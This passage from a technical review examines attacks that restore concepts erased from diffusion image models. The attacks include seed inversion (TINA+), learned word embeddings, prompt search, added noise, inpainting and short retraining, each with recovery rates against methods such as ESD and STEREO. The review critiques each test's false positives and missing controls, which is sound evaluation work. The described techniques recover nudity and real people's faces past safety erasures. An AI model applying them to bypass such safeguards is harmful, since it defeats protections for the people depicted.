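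The ratio can also hide a large change. After EraseDiff removed nudity, the seeds of nude pictures lay more than five times as far from random seeds as before. The reference seeds lay almost fourteen times as far, because the method had disturbed the whole model, so the ratio fell from 1.37 to 0.54. The likelihood formula also depends only on a seed's length, and a seed of exactly the right length can still contain a pattern that random noise would almost never show.

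Rusanovsky and colleagues then tested whether a picture has only one such seed. They started from ten unrelated photographs and adjusted the latent of each until the decoder turned it into the target picture. They then inverted each latent separately. The resulting seeds pointed in clearly different directions, yet all regenerated recognisable versions of the target, at somewhat lower quality. If every erased picture has many distant seeds, blocking them one at a time would not work, and the paper suggests that complete erasure may be intractable.

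However, the same procedure also finds many distant seeds in the original model. Their variety comes from adjusting the input to the decoder, which these erasure methods leave alone. A deterministic sampler has so many possible inputs that finding many seeds is less surprising than it first seems. The number of seeds shows that blocking particular ones would fail as a defence, but it doesn't measure how much information about churches the weights contain.

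Rusanovsky and colleagues also tested whether inversion can reproduce anything. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result on a model with churches erased. The copy was poor, at 15 decibels, and the seed was less likely than that of the intact picture. Inversion evidently works better on coherent pictures. An intact picture of something the model had never learnt would make a more telling comparison, because shuffling destroys ordinary edges and surfaces along with the church.

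### Recovery where prompts fail

A clever prompt could also defeat most of the erasure methods in these early tests. Xiang and colleagues tested harder cases with TINA+, an improved version of their text-free inversion attack, TINA. It uses an empty prompt throughout and searches at each step for a latent that satisfies the exact equation. It also restricts the search path to exclude a kind of false success that occurs even in untrained networks. The target images come from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a classifier checks whether the regenerated images contain the erased concept.

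The experiments covered twelve erasure methods and four tasks (nudity, Van Gogh's style, objects and celebrity faces), with each method applied only to tasks it was designed for. The table compares TINA+ with UnlearnDiffAtk, an automated prompt search that was the best of five text-based attacks. The averages cover eight erasure methods for each target.

| Recovery rate (%) | Average, prompt search | Average, TINA+ | STEREO, prompt search | STEREO, TINA+ |
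|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.5 | 91.7 | 25.4 | 97.5 |
| Van Gogh's style | 46.9 | 66.8 | 0 | 46 |
| Church | 49.8 | 89.5 | 10 | 78 |
| Garbage truck | 39.3 | 79.3 | 6 | 66 |
| Parachute | 56.8 | 88.5 | 6 | 80 |
| Tench | 32.3 | 75.0 | 2 | 66 |

The contrast is sharpest for faces. When STEREO erased the identities of Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert, all five text-based attacks recovered nothing, while TINA+ succeeded in 94%, 46% and 64% of cases. Against ESD, both the prompt search and TINA+ succeeded more than 90% of the time. These results are consistent with the idea that STEREO, which trains against text-based attacks, prevents recovery through text but not by other means. Textual inversion, an attack that learns a new word embedding, also did far worse than TINA+ against STEREO.

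AdvUnlearn's results are easier to interpret because it leaves the U-Net unchanged. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 68% of cases, compared with 2% for the prompt search. The test correctly shows that the U-Net retains the style, though the method's description already implies this.

Prompt search sometimes recovers more than TINA+. Against Forget-Me-Not, which weakens the cross-attention between the image and the concept's words, prompt search recovered objects in 98% to 100% of cases and TINA+ in 82% to 94%. When both succeed, the prompt is better evidence of residual knowledge because it is too short to contain the picture.

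In the detailed results, TINA+'s success rate varies little across erasure methods. For churches, it ranged from 78% to 94%, while the prompt search's ranged from 4% to 98%. Perhaps all these methods leave the visual knowledge nearly intact, or the test may respond only weakly to what they change.

Xiang and colleagues offer evidence for the first reading from inside the network. They plotted the seeds for four erased objects on a two-dimensional map and found no grouping by object. When they fed the seeds into the models erased by ESD and plotted the U-Net's internal activations, they found four clear clusters. They consider this consistent with the seeds activating leftover representations of the concepts. But each object had its own erased model, so the activations might have formed four clusters only because they came from four different networks. The seeds might also contain information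 about their objects that a two-dimensional map doesn't show.

The effect also occurs in PixArt, an image model built on a transformer rather than a U-Net. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced no parachute for any of 50 target pictures, but TINA+ brought the parachute back for 42 of them.

### From a seed back to a prompt

An erased model might be able to regenerate a given picture of the concept and still be unable to draw a new one on request. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, connected the two abilities by using inversion to prepare data for a short retraining. They inverted a few pictures of the erased concept part of the way, blended pairs of the resulting latents, and had the erased model generate more pictures from the blends. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model's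 weights, on this enlarged set and tested the model with ordinary prompts.

In the terms used earlier, this tests whether the concept is relearnable. The score is the share of the lost performance that returns:

$$\mathrm{KRS} = \frac{P_{\text{retrained}} - P_{\text{erased}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{erased}}}$$

ESD's rate of detected nudity rose from 20% to 68%, a recovery score of 60%. AdvUnlearn's rose from 8% to 25%, while the rate for Scissorhands, which targets the weights most sensitive to the concept, stayed at zero. Polowczyk and colleagues call ESD's result short-term forgetting, in which the concept is hidden, and the other two long-term forgetting, in which something else has replaced it.

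Not all the cases fit that description. AdvUnlearn is classed as long-term forgetting, but its U-Net is unchanged, so the slow recovery must come from the altered text encoder and not from replaced visual knowledge. Scissorhands did lasting damage, but much of it was indiscriminate. On the model with nudity erased, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real photographs rose from 17 to 129.

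Polowczyk and colleagues also used plain inversion as a quick diagnostic. A model erased by ESD regenerated the erased images, while the outputs of a model erased by MACE, a method built to erase many concepts at once, diverged from them. They took this as a sign that MACE erases more thoroughly. But TINA+ later recovered nudity from MACE in 93% of cases, which suggests that plain inversion had failed because it wasn't accurate enough.

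Their most persuasive experiment tests whether the retraining taught the model anything new. They restored nudity in the ESD model using only pictures of men, then asked for pictures of women. In 100 pictures, detections of exposed female breasts rose from 39 to 158, the same number as in the original model. The retraining pictures can't have supplied that anatomy, so the model must have had it already. This is better evidence of residual knowledge than a faithful copy, because the output contains something the auditor did not put in.

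### The case for a cut link

Researchers have concluded from results like these that current erasure methods cut the link from text to image but leave the visual knowledge intact. The strongest version of their argument starts with the empty prompt, which contains nothing about the target, so a success cannot depend on overlooked wording. The erased model carries out both the inversion and the regeneration, so no other model contributes half-finished pictures, as the original model did in the Van Gogh test of Lu and colleagues. The seed looks like noise, so only the erased network could be turning it into a recognisable face. The same thing happens whether a method edits cross-attention, the rest of the U-Net or the text encoder, so the fault must lie in what the methods share, which is the assumption that a concept is gone once words no longer lead to it. Xiang and colleagues wrote in March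 2026 that TINA's success "proves that current methods merely obscure concepts". Weng and colleagues and Rusanovsky and colleagues reached much the same conclusion.

The argument that the network must retain the concept because nothing else could supply it is weak, since the search has also shaped the seed to fit one particular picture. Weng and colleagues indirectly test how much recovery depends on the seed. As a defence, they located the target's region in the partly denoised latent, replaced it with fresh noise, and let the erased model continue denoising. Recovery with an empty prompt fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. The weights had not changed, so the drop came from removing the part of the latent that led to the object. The test leaves open whether that part had merely selected an airplane or also described one.

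The two tests of Scissorhands differ even more clearly. TINA+ regenerated churches, parachutes and garbage trucks from Scissorhands models 84% to 90% of the time. When Polowczyk and colleagues retrained models erased with Scissorhands, they recovered 2% for churches and nothing for the other two. If the visual knowledge were intact and only its link to the words were missing, a short retraining should have restored more than that. The text side may have been too badly damaged to repair quickly, or the inversions may have succeeded because each seed already contained most of its picture.

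By August 2026, Xiang and colleagues had moderated their claim after finding that the original TINA could also regenerate its targets from a network with random weights. They now write of "stronger evidence" that current methods "often" obscure concepts.

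## Untrained networks that pass the same test

To check their own method, Xiang and colleagues filled a U-Net with random weights and ran the audit on it. Such a network has never seen a face or a painting. It is therefore a negative control, a model known to lack the target knowledge, and every success on it is a false positive. (The decoder must have been the trained one, because a random decoder could not turn any latent into a recognisable face.) They tried 50 pictures of Taylor Swift and 50 in Van Gogh's style, with four versions of the test:

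| Recovery rate on an untrained network (%) | Taylor Swift | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 86 | 48 |
| TINA | 88 | 60 |
| TINA, starting from a noised picture | 60 | 28 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

An output counted as a success for Taylor Swift if it contained a face that the detector matched to her ahead of every other celebrity it could recognise. Plain inversion succeeded 43 times out of 50 on an untrained U-Net with random weights. In March 2026, Xiang and colleagues had called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists, but by that standard the untrained network would also contain visual knowledge of Taylor Swift.

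TINA's more accurate inversion made the problem slightly worse. It added one false positive for Swift and six for Van Gogh, and its copies were closer to the targets on all three measures of visual similarity. Its 60% rate for Van Gogh happens to match what TINA+ later reached on a model erased with ESD.

### How a picture gets through

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an encoded picture and a seed latent are both arrays of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so the seed has room for the whole picture. The sampler also carries the latent from each step to the next, and the U-Net only supplies a correction. The network never has to rebuild the picture from a short description.

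An extreme case makes this clearer. Suppose an untrained network always predicts zero noise. The exact inversion step, $z_t = a_t z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta$, then only multiplies the latent by $a_t$. Since $a_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$, the factors of all the steps combine to give

$$z_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\;z_0$$

In Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ is about 0.07, so the "seed" is just the encoded picture scaled to about 7%. Running the sampler forwards divides by the same factor and returns the picture intact.

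A real untrained network predicts something other than zero, but this makes little difference because the exact equation is just the sampling step rearranged. If $z_t$ satisfies it, a DDIM step from $z_t$ leads back to $z_{t-1}$ whatever the weights are. Xiang and colleagues regenerate their pictures with a different deterministic sampler, so in their experiments inversion and sampling cancel only approximately, though evidently well enough to reproduce the pictures.

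People who edit images have long regarded this property as a strength. *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, notes that with enough steps DDIM inversion can in theory guarantee a perfect reconstruction from a seed that contains all the features of the source picture. An editor needs this to change the sky in a photograph, but an auditor who wants to know what the weights contain would prefer a seed that lacks some of those features, so that the weights have to supply them.

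The same property may explain an odd result from Rusanovsky and colleagues. When they inverted pictures of tench, the average quality of the copies was 31.41 decibels for the original model and for all seven erased ones, including Scissorhands, which changes the weights drastically. If the score depended on each U-Net's remaining knowledge of fish, one would expect at least the second decimal to vary. The autoencoder is the only part that all eight models share unchanged, so the inversions were probably accurate enough that the only remaining error came from the autoencoder.

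### Penalising latents that shrink

TINA+ skips the first tenth of TINA's inversion steps and instead adds random noise to the encoded picture, in the proportion that the noise schedule prescribes for that point. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) had traced much of the error in DDIM inversion to these early steps and proposed the same replacement. On the untrained network, this change reduced the false positives to 60% and 28%. An untrained network can't remove noise, so the added noise probably stays in the finished picture and hides some of the targets from the detectors, though the rest of the picture still gets through.

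The other change penalizes latents that are too short. Xiang and colleagues call a latent's squared length its energy. In the noising formula given earlier, $z_t$ is the encoded picture scaled by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ plus noise scaled by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Its energy is therefore the sum of $\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2$ from the picture, $(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|\epsilon\|^2$ from the noise, and a cross term, $2\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\bar\alpha_t}\;z_0^{\top}\epsilon$.

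The noise $\epsilon$ consists of $D = 16{,}384$ independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The cross term averages zero, and $\|\epsilon\|^2$ averages $D$, so the expected energy is

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

For the spread around this value, one needs the variances of the two random terms. The variance of $z_0^{\top}\epsilon$ is $\|z_0\|^2$, that of $\|\epsilon\|^2$ is $2D$, and the two are uncorrelated because the noise is symmetric around zero. Hence

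$$v_t = 4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|z_0\|^2 + 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D$$

The energy score expresses how far a latent's energy lies from the expected value, in standard deviations:

$$r_t = \frac{\|z_t\|^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

At the noisy end, $\bar\alpha_t$ is almost zero, so the expected energy is close to 16,384 and the standard deviation is about 181. The faint copy in the example has almost no energy and scores about −90. The measurements on the untrained network are consistent with this example. The energy fell instead of rising from that of the encoded picture to that of pure noise, and the score became extremely negative. The score stayed moderate on the original Stable Diffusion.

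TINA+ adds the following term to the error that it minimises at each step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eng}} = \max(0,\,-r_t - 10)^2$$

The penalty is zero until the energy falls more than ten standard deviations below its expected value. At the noisy end, this permits a latent about 6% shorter than a typical one, which random noise would almost never produce. The penalty does not apply to latents that are too long, because Xiang and colleagues saw the failure only in latents that were too short and did not want to disturb paths that deviate mildly. On the original Stable Diffusion, the penalty hardly ever takes effect. On the untrained network, it reduced the false positives to zero, presumably because no path through that network can both satisfy the sampling equation and keep the right length.

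One could instead run the original TINA and discard any result with a bad score. Xiang and colleagues reject this option because the search would still return a recognisable picture of Taylor Swift, whereas the penalty makes it fail visibly. They tested their solution on the same network that revealed the problem. A penalty designed to stop a picture from shrinking as it passes through an untrained network may not stop other kinds of false positive.

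### Seeds of the right length

For a fixed target picture and noise level, the energy score depends only on the latent's length. The Gaussian likelihood behind Rusanovsky and colleagues' relative distance also depends only on length. An encoded photograph rescaled to a length of 128, the typical length of a random seed, therefore gets the same likelihood as random noise and an energy score near zero, even though it is still plainly a photograph.

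Rusanovsky and colleagues show something similar in an appendix. They rescaled a noise vector to different lengths and had the model draw a cat from each version. The negative log-likelihood was 20,000 at length 100, 23,200 at length 128 and 31,200 at length 180. A vector of zeros had the best value, 15,000, but produced a poor picture. They therefore use the likelihood only in comparison with that of random seeds, which solves the problem of scale but cannot make the measure sensitive to patterns. They report that a shuffled church has a less likely seed than an intact one, but the figures imply only that its seed was about 5% longer.

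Patterns survive in the seeds of trained models. Staniszewski and colleagues inverted pictures on seven diffusion models and measured the strongest correlations between numbers within small patches of each seed. The average was 0.155 for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, and 0.498 for DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels, compared with 0.036 for real noise. Some seeds show the rough shape of the original object, because smooth areas such as sky leave flatter noise. Replacing the first inversion steps with real noise removed most of this structure, so TINA+'s seeds probably contain less of it than seeds from plain inversion.

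A seed without visible structure could still determine its picture completely, because reversible steps can scramble a picture beyond recognition without losing any information, as encryption does with text. Inspecting the seed alone therefore cannot establish how much the weights contributed. That requires running the same test on a model that lacks the knowledge and measuring how often it passes.

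### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how such a comparison should affect an auditor's opinion:

$$\frac{P(\text{knows}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{ignorant}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{knows})}{P(\text{ignorant})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{knows})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{ignorant})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Its numerator can't exceed 1. If a network with no knowledge of Taylor Swift passes the original TINA test for her 88% of the time, the ratio is at most 1/0.88, or about 1.14. An auditor who considered the two possibilities equally likely could then raise their estimate from 50% to at most about 53% after seeing a picture pass. For Van Gogh, where the untrained network passed 60% of the time, the ratio is at most 1.67, and the estimate could rise to about 63%.

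TINA+ does much better on this measure. It had no successes in 50 attempts, which puts the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate at 5.8%, since at that rate 50 straight failures would happen one time in twenty. On the model from which STEREO had erased Taylor Swift, TINA+ succeeded 94% of the time. If that is the pass rate for models that retain knowledge of her face, the ratio is 0.94/0.058, or about 16, and possibly much higher if the true false-positive rate is lower. The auditor could then move from 50% to at least 94% confidence.

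But "ignorant" here means a network with random weights, and the erased model is clearly not that, since it still draws dogs, kitchens and other people's faces. The question is whether it differs from a model that can draw faces in general but has never seen this one. If a model of that kind passed 90% of the time, the ratio against it would be 0.94/0.90, or 1.04, and the erased model's success would be almost no evidence that it still knows this face. Testing more pictures on the untrained network would raise the ratio of 16 but wouldn't help answer that question.

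The rate may be high. The energy penalty works on the untrained network because that network does not supply noise of the right strength. But any well-trained diffusion model has learnt to supply noise of the right strength, whatever its training pictures showed.

### A trained model without the concept

The closest existing experiment comes from research on a different question. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, wanted to generate unfamiliar kinds of picture without retraining a model. They took a diffusion model trained only on photographs of dogs' faces, inverted 1,000 pictures of each of several other kinds, and measured the average error of the copies:

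| Pictures inverted on the dog model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 |
| Human faces | 0.073 |
| Churches | 0.074 |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 |
| Galaxies | 0.067 |

The model reconstructed churches about as accurately as it reconstructed dogs. Its reconstructions of human faces were comparable in accuracy to those of four other methods, which had errors of 0.062 to 0.092 when tested on the kind of picture their generator had been trained on. If someone had presented this network as a face model with faces erased, a reconstruction test would have wrongly indicated that knowledge of faces remained.

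The length of a seed revealed little about what its picture showed. The distances and angles that Zhu and colleagues report between seeds imply that the average lengths for dogs, human faces, churches and bedrooms differed by less than 1%. The dogs' seeds were the shortest, so a penalty on short latents would not have penalized the unfamiliar pictures more. Yet a simple linear classifier, given only the seeds, could distinguish dogs from human faces with 97% accuracy and churches from bedrooms with 99% accuracy. The same kind of classifier would be a stronger check on TINA+'s seeds than a two-dimensional map.

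Zhu and colleagues also reduced the seed's control over the result by adding fresh noise during sampling. With a deterministic sampler, the dog model reproduced a human face from its seed, but as they added more noise, the face gradually turned into a dog. The model could generate a face from the seed but could not restore one that noise had altered. An auditor could run this test on an erased model to see whether Taylor Swift's face survives or drifts towards someone else's. The original model would need the same test, since with an empty prompt it might drift as well.

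They also used the unchanged model to make new pictures of the unfamiliar kind, by moving from the seed of one unfamiliar picture towards other points estimated from a set of such seeds. Polowczyk and colleagues, in the retraining experiment described earlier, blended inverted latents in a similar way to obtain extra pictures of an erased concept. So an erased model's ability to draw such blends is not good evidence that it remembers the concept. This objection applies less to their test with male and female anatomy, because the retraining pictures did not show what later appeared.

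The dog experiment is not quite the missing control, because its model works on pixels, takes no text and has not gone through erasure. Zhu and colleagues also used DDIM inversion without an energy penalty, and they measured error instead of running a detector, so their result gives no false-positive rate for the formula. The experiment does show that a trained model can reproduce pictures of things it has never seen. *DiffusionCLIP* (2021) had already used nearly perfect inversion to edit pictures from domains outside its model's training data.

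In *Few-Shot Image Generation by Conditional Relaxing Diffusion Inversion*, Cao and Gong (2024) got the opposite result with a different kind of search. They learnt a correction to the network's noise predictions instead of looking for a seed, and the correction had to work from many randomly noised versions of the target. Pictures similar to the training data needed only one correction for the whole process, while less similar ones needed separate corrections for different stages. A model trained on human faces could not rebuild bedrooms even with a new correction at every step. Cao and Gong suggest using the number of corrections to measure how far a model's knowledge applies to a new subject. An auditor could use this measure without a pass mark by comparing the number for an erased concept with the numbers for familiar and unfamiliar ones. However, Cao and Gong mention the bedroom failure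 only as an observation and did not test erased models.

The evidence on how well Stable Diffusion can reproduce unfamiliar pictures is mixed. *ReNoise* (2024) describes real photographs as particularly hard to invert, because they need not resemble anything the model would generate. *TF-ICON* (2023) found large errors when inverting them with Stable Diffusion, both with and without a prompt, but *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports reasonable reconstructions with an accurate prompt, an approximate one or none. The inversion methods may differ in accuracy, or the papers may have different standards for a good copy. Xiang and colleagues took their targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so those pictures are highly typical of the model. A control that used photographs of unfamiliar things might fail only because photographs are harder to invert, so the two sets of pictures would have to come from comparable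 sources.

A fair comparison for faces doesn't require training a new model. One could take the model with Taylor Swift erased and invert photographs of her and similar photographs of private individuals who are very unlikely to be in the training data. A face-matching program would check whether each output shows the right person. If the outputs matched the strangers as often as they matched Swift, her matches would be no evidence that the model had retained knowledge of her in particular. The test still wouldn't show how much of each face came from the seed.

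A suitable model already exists for Van Gogh. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built Blank Canvas Diffusion, which follows the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained its autoencoder and U-Net from scratch on about 9 million photographs, after filtering out pictures that contained art. They checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand and found no paintings, though 71 contained some other kind of artwork, such as a sculpture or a logo. They also replaced CLIP's text encoder with one trained only on text, so that no knowledge of what paintings look like could enter through the encoder. Training took 11,432 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what Stable Diffusion 1.4 needed.

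Ren and colleagues found that a model trained without art could learn an artist's style from between 9 and 50 paintings, so quick relearning does not prove residual knowledge. They used inversion to restyle photographs, but did not test whether the model could regenerate a painting before it was trained on those examples. Running TINA+ on that earlier model with the same 50 Van Gogh targets would test this, provided that its autoencoder, which was also trained without paintings, can encode and decode the targets without losing the style. If TINA+ recovered the style about 60% of the time, as it did on the ESD model, the ESD result would be no evidence that ESD had left Van Gogh's style in the weights. If it almost always failed, the ESD result would be much stronger evidence of residual knowledge than a comparison with an untrained network can make it.

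## Other ways to bring back an erased image concept

A seed latent can encode a whole image, so when an erased model regenerates a church from one, it is hard to tell how much of the church came from the model's weights. Other tests give the model a made-up word, extra noise, or part of an image, steer its internal activations, or train it a little more. These tests also supply some information about the concept, but the kind and amount vary widely.

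### Learning a new word

Textual inversion began as a tool for personalising image models. Someone who wants pictures of their own cat on the moon has no word that makes the model draw that particular cat. They can add a placeholder word to the vocabulary and search for an embedding $v$ that makes the word fit a few photographs:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))\right\|_2^2\right]$$

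Here $c(v)$ is an encoded prompt such as "a photo of X", with $v$ in place of X. Training uses the model's original loss but updates only $v$, leaving the weights $\theta$ frozen. Because the photograph and the noise change from step to step, $v$ has to capture what helps across all of them. The learned $v$ works in any prompt and from any random seed.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied this tool to seven erasure methods, all they knew of for Stable Diffusion at the time. They assumed an attacker who has the erased model's weights but is not allowed to change them, and who can find example pictures with an image search. They used 6 examples for an artist's style, 25 for a person and 30 for an object. Five of the methods, including ESD, UCE and Forget-Me-Not, edit the weights. The other two, Negative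 Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, instead steer the sampler away from the concept.

When the prompt named one of ten erased objects, a classifier recognised the object in an average of 9.9% of the pictures across the seven methods. Replacing the name with the learned word raised the average to 57.9%. The rate rose from 0.2% to 60.1% for ESD and from 2.9% to 59.4% for UCE, compared with 77.9% for the original model. For the faces of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, the average rose from 8.2% to 67.1%. Fifty people also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well pictures matched an artist's style, and the average rose from 1.31 to 3.7. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods work like input filters, which block certain words but leave the concept reachable through other embeddings.

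The two methods that don't change the weights provide a rough ceiling, since they removed nothing from the model. The learned words scored 76.2% and 79.5% on them. The comparison isn't exact, because Pham and colleagues had to change the search for these two methods so that the new word would cancel the steering. ESD and UCE came fairly close to this ceiling. Erasure may still have removed something from a model with a high score, because the search optimises the word for the examples, which can make up for some damage. On the ESD model, the learned word for "church" succeeded 87.4% of the time, more often than the plain word did on the original model (79.6%).

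The results for single objects vary widely. On models erased with Forget-Me-Not, learned words brought back parachutes 93.4% of the time but never churches or English springers (a breed of dog). Pham and colleagues found that in the few cases where the attack failed, the model could also be poor at drawing unrelated things.

### Pictures that go beyond the examples

A word embedding takes up only 1.5 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, which is too little to hold 30 photographs, and nothing in the search favors storing any one of them. More importantly, the output is a new picture. If the word produces churches from random seeds, with different towers, weather and viewpoints, then most of what makes each picture a church has to come from the weights. In a test that redraws one picture, by contrast, the auditor already had every detail of the output.

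Pham and colleagues tested whether their learned words generalise by using them in prompts that put the erased concept in new scenes. The erased models did about as well as the original Stable Diffusion. The original model also drew Van Gogh's style when given the word they had learned for it on an erased model. They regard this transfer as further evidence that erasure had only moved the concept elsewhere among the embeddings.

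If a vector found using the erased model also works in the original model, it probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the erased network, since such a vector would be unlikely to work with other weights. But the vector may only describe thick, swirling strokes, which the original model could also produce from that description. Testing the vector in new scenes has a similar weakness, because drawing a cat in Van Gogh's style requires knowledge of cats, which the erasure did not target.

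An output is most convincing when it shows a feature that is specific to the concept and absent from the examples. Polowczyk and colleagues met this standard when retraining on pictures of men brought back female anatomy. With textual inversion, one could learn a word from photographs of church fronts and then ask for the interior, although a model that can generate other large halls might get part of it right anyway. For a face, one could learn the word from pictures of a person at fifty and ask for the same person at twenty.

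Any such test still needs a negative control, because textual inversion was designed to make models draw things they had never seen. Pham and colleagues ran two checks for this problem in 2023. They first used textual inversion to learn a word for each of four film characters. To check what the model had probably seen, they searched LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, and found many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales but few or none of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. The learned words worked much worse for the two rare characters. They then trained two small diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and the other without any zeros. A learned word for zero worked worse on the model trained without zeros.

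The digit experiment includes a control that the seed tests lacked, a trained model that differs from another only in the missing concept. But the results are only a few sample pictures, with no success rates. A model that does "worse" without the concept could still produce many false positives, especially for a style or a simple object that it could assemble from things it knows.

Xiang and colleagues compared this attack with TINA+ on models from which STEREO had erased concepts. The learned word recovered Van Gogh's style in 4% of cases and TINA+ in 46%. For nudity the rates were 17% and 97%, and for one of the erased objects 2% and 66%. The learned word has to produce the concept from random seeds through a text path that STEREO has trained against. TINA+ has neither constraint, so the gap doesn't show that textual inversion is simply the weaker search. The model may have kept its visual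 knowledge behind a blocked text path, or it may have lost that knowledge while the seeds used by TINA+ supplied most of each picture.

### Seven models and a battery of tests

Lu and colleagues ran several tests on the same erased models, so their results show how much the conclusion about erasure depends on the test. They included ESD, UCE, STEREO and three other erasure methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its loss on pictures of the concept. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. RECE repeatedly looks for embeddings that bring the concept back and edits the cross-attention layers to block them. The table gives the share of pictures that a classifier recognised as the erased concept. The last column instead gives the share recognised as an unrelated concept that the prompt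 had asked for.

| Recognised (%) | Concept's name | Textual inversion | Prompt search | Added noise | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
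| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

The methods differ most under textual inversion. RECE looks fairly safe against the prompt search, which brings the concept back in 7.2% of pictures, but a word learned through textual inversion brings it back in 58.2%.

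The two "finishing" columns extend the earlier Van Gogh test, in which the erased model completes a picture that the original model began. All seven erased models received latents made in the same way, but after ten steps UCE turned 62.1% of them into the concept and gradient ascent only 3.2%. The half-finished latent therefore can't explain the whole result, and the difference must come from the erased models. That difference doesn't necessarily measure how much each model knows, because the prompt still names the concept and a method like ESD has trained the network to steer away from that name. A low score may mean that the model lacks the concept or that it is steering strongly away from it.

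STEREO's result changes most between the two columns, from 3.2% of pictures finished as the concept after five steps of help to 21.2% after ten. Lu and colleagues count this against STEREO, because a model that had resisted the text-based attacks responded to visual context. But the extra five steps also determine more of the picture. Measuring their contribution would require giving the same latents to a model trained without the concept.

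The noise test supplies the least outside information about the concept. It uses the concept's ordinary name and an ordinary seed, but adds more random noise after each denoising step than the sampler normally would. Lu and colleagues suggest that an erased model may steer the image only weakly away from the concept, so the added noise can push it back. Their mathematical argument for this assumes that the erased model's predictions still contain traces of the concept, so it can explain a recovery but is not evidence that those traces exist.

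There is also a simpler explanation for part of the effect. For every prompt, the test makes 24 pictures with different noise settings and keeps the one that CLIP scores as most like the target. Suppose a model draws the object by luck in 1% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in 24 is then

$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 0.21$$

A rate of 21% is not far below the 27.7% that Lu and colleagues report for ESD-u, which had a rate of 1.0% with the plain name. Noise probably helps somewhat, because standard samplers that add a normal amount of noise already reached 13% to 21% on ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE. Still, anyone who repeats the test should give the deterministic sampler 24 attempts too, each with a different seed.

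Inpainting is the hardest test to interpret. The auditor covers a square in the middle of a picture of the concept and has the erased model fill it in. A classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, even for gradient ascent and STEREO, compared with 77.7% for the original model. But the square covers only 19% of the picture, and the classifier was given the whole picture, so it may have recognised a church from the visible walls and spire. Filling the square with plain grey would show how often the classifier recognises the concept from the surroundings alone. Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how well the filled square alone matched the concept's name. The score was 29.5 for the original model and between 22.7 (STEREO) and 26.9 (UCE) for the erased ones.

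They observe that a model erased with Task Vector, which resists textual inversion, still fills in a recognisable *Starry Night*, and they argue that a model with no knowledge of the concept should be unable to do this. That standard seems too strict for a style, because a model given four fifths of the painting could continue the swirls without having learnt who painted them.

The published version adds a test in which a small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in noisy latents, guides image generation at every step. Lu and colleagues report that this test revealed traces of the concept even in models that had withstood other tests. The classifier has itself learned what the concept looks like, and its corrections pass some of that information into the image, so this test needs a control, as the seed searches do.

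The last column of the table shows how often each model still draws unrelated concepts recognisably, using the other concepts in the study as the unrelated ones. The original model does so about 78% of the time, and UCE almost keeps that level. STEREO, Task Vector and gradient ascent, the three methods against which textual inversion had little success, fall to between 52% and 60%. Lu and colleagues suggest that aggressive changes distort neighbouring concepts too. This makes a failed search harder for an auditor to interpret, since a model that has trouble drawing anything will also have trouble drawing the target. However, general damage cannot fully explain the result for gradient ascent, because its model still drew the unrelated concept in about half of the pictures, but the erased one in only 0.6% of those made with a learned word.

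### Borrowing directions from the original model

A recent audit works on the activations inside the network. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) present SAE-Audit, which takes its name from the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\tilde h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

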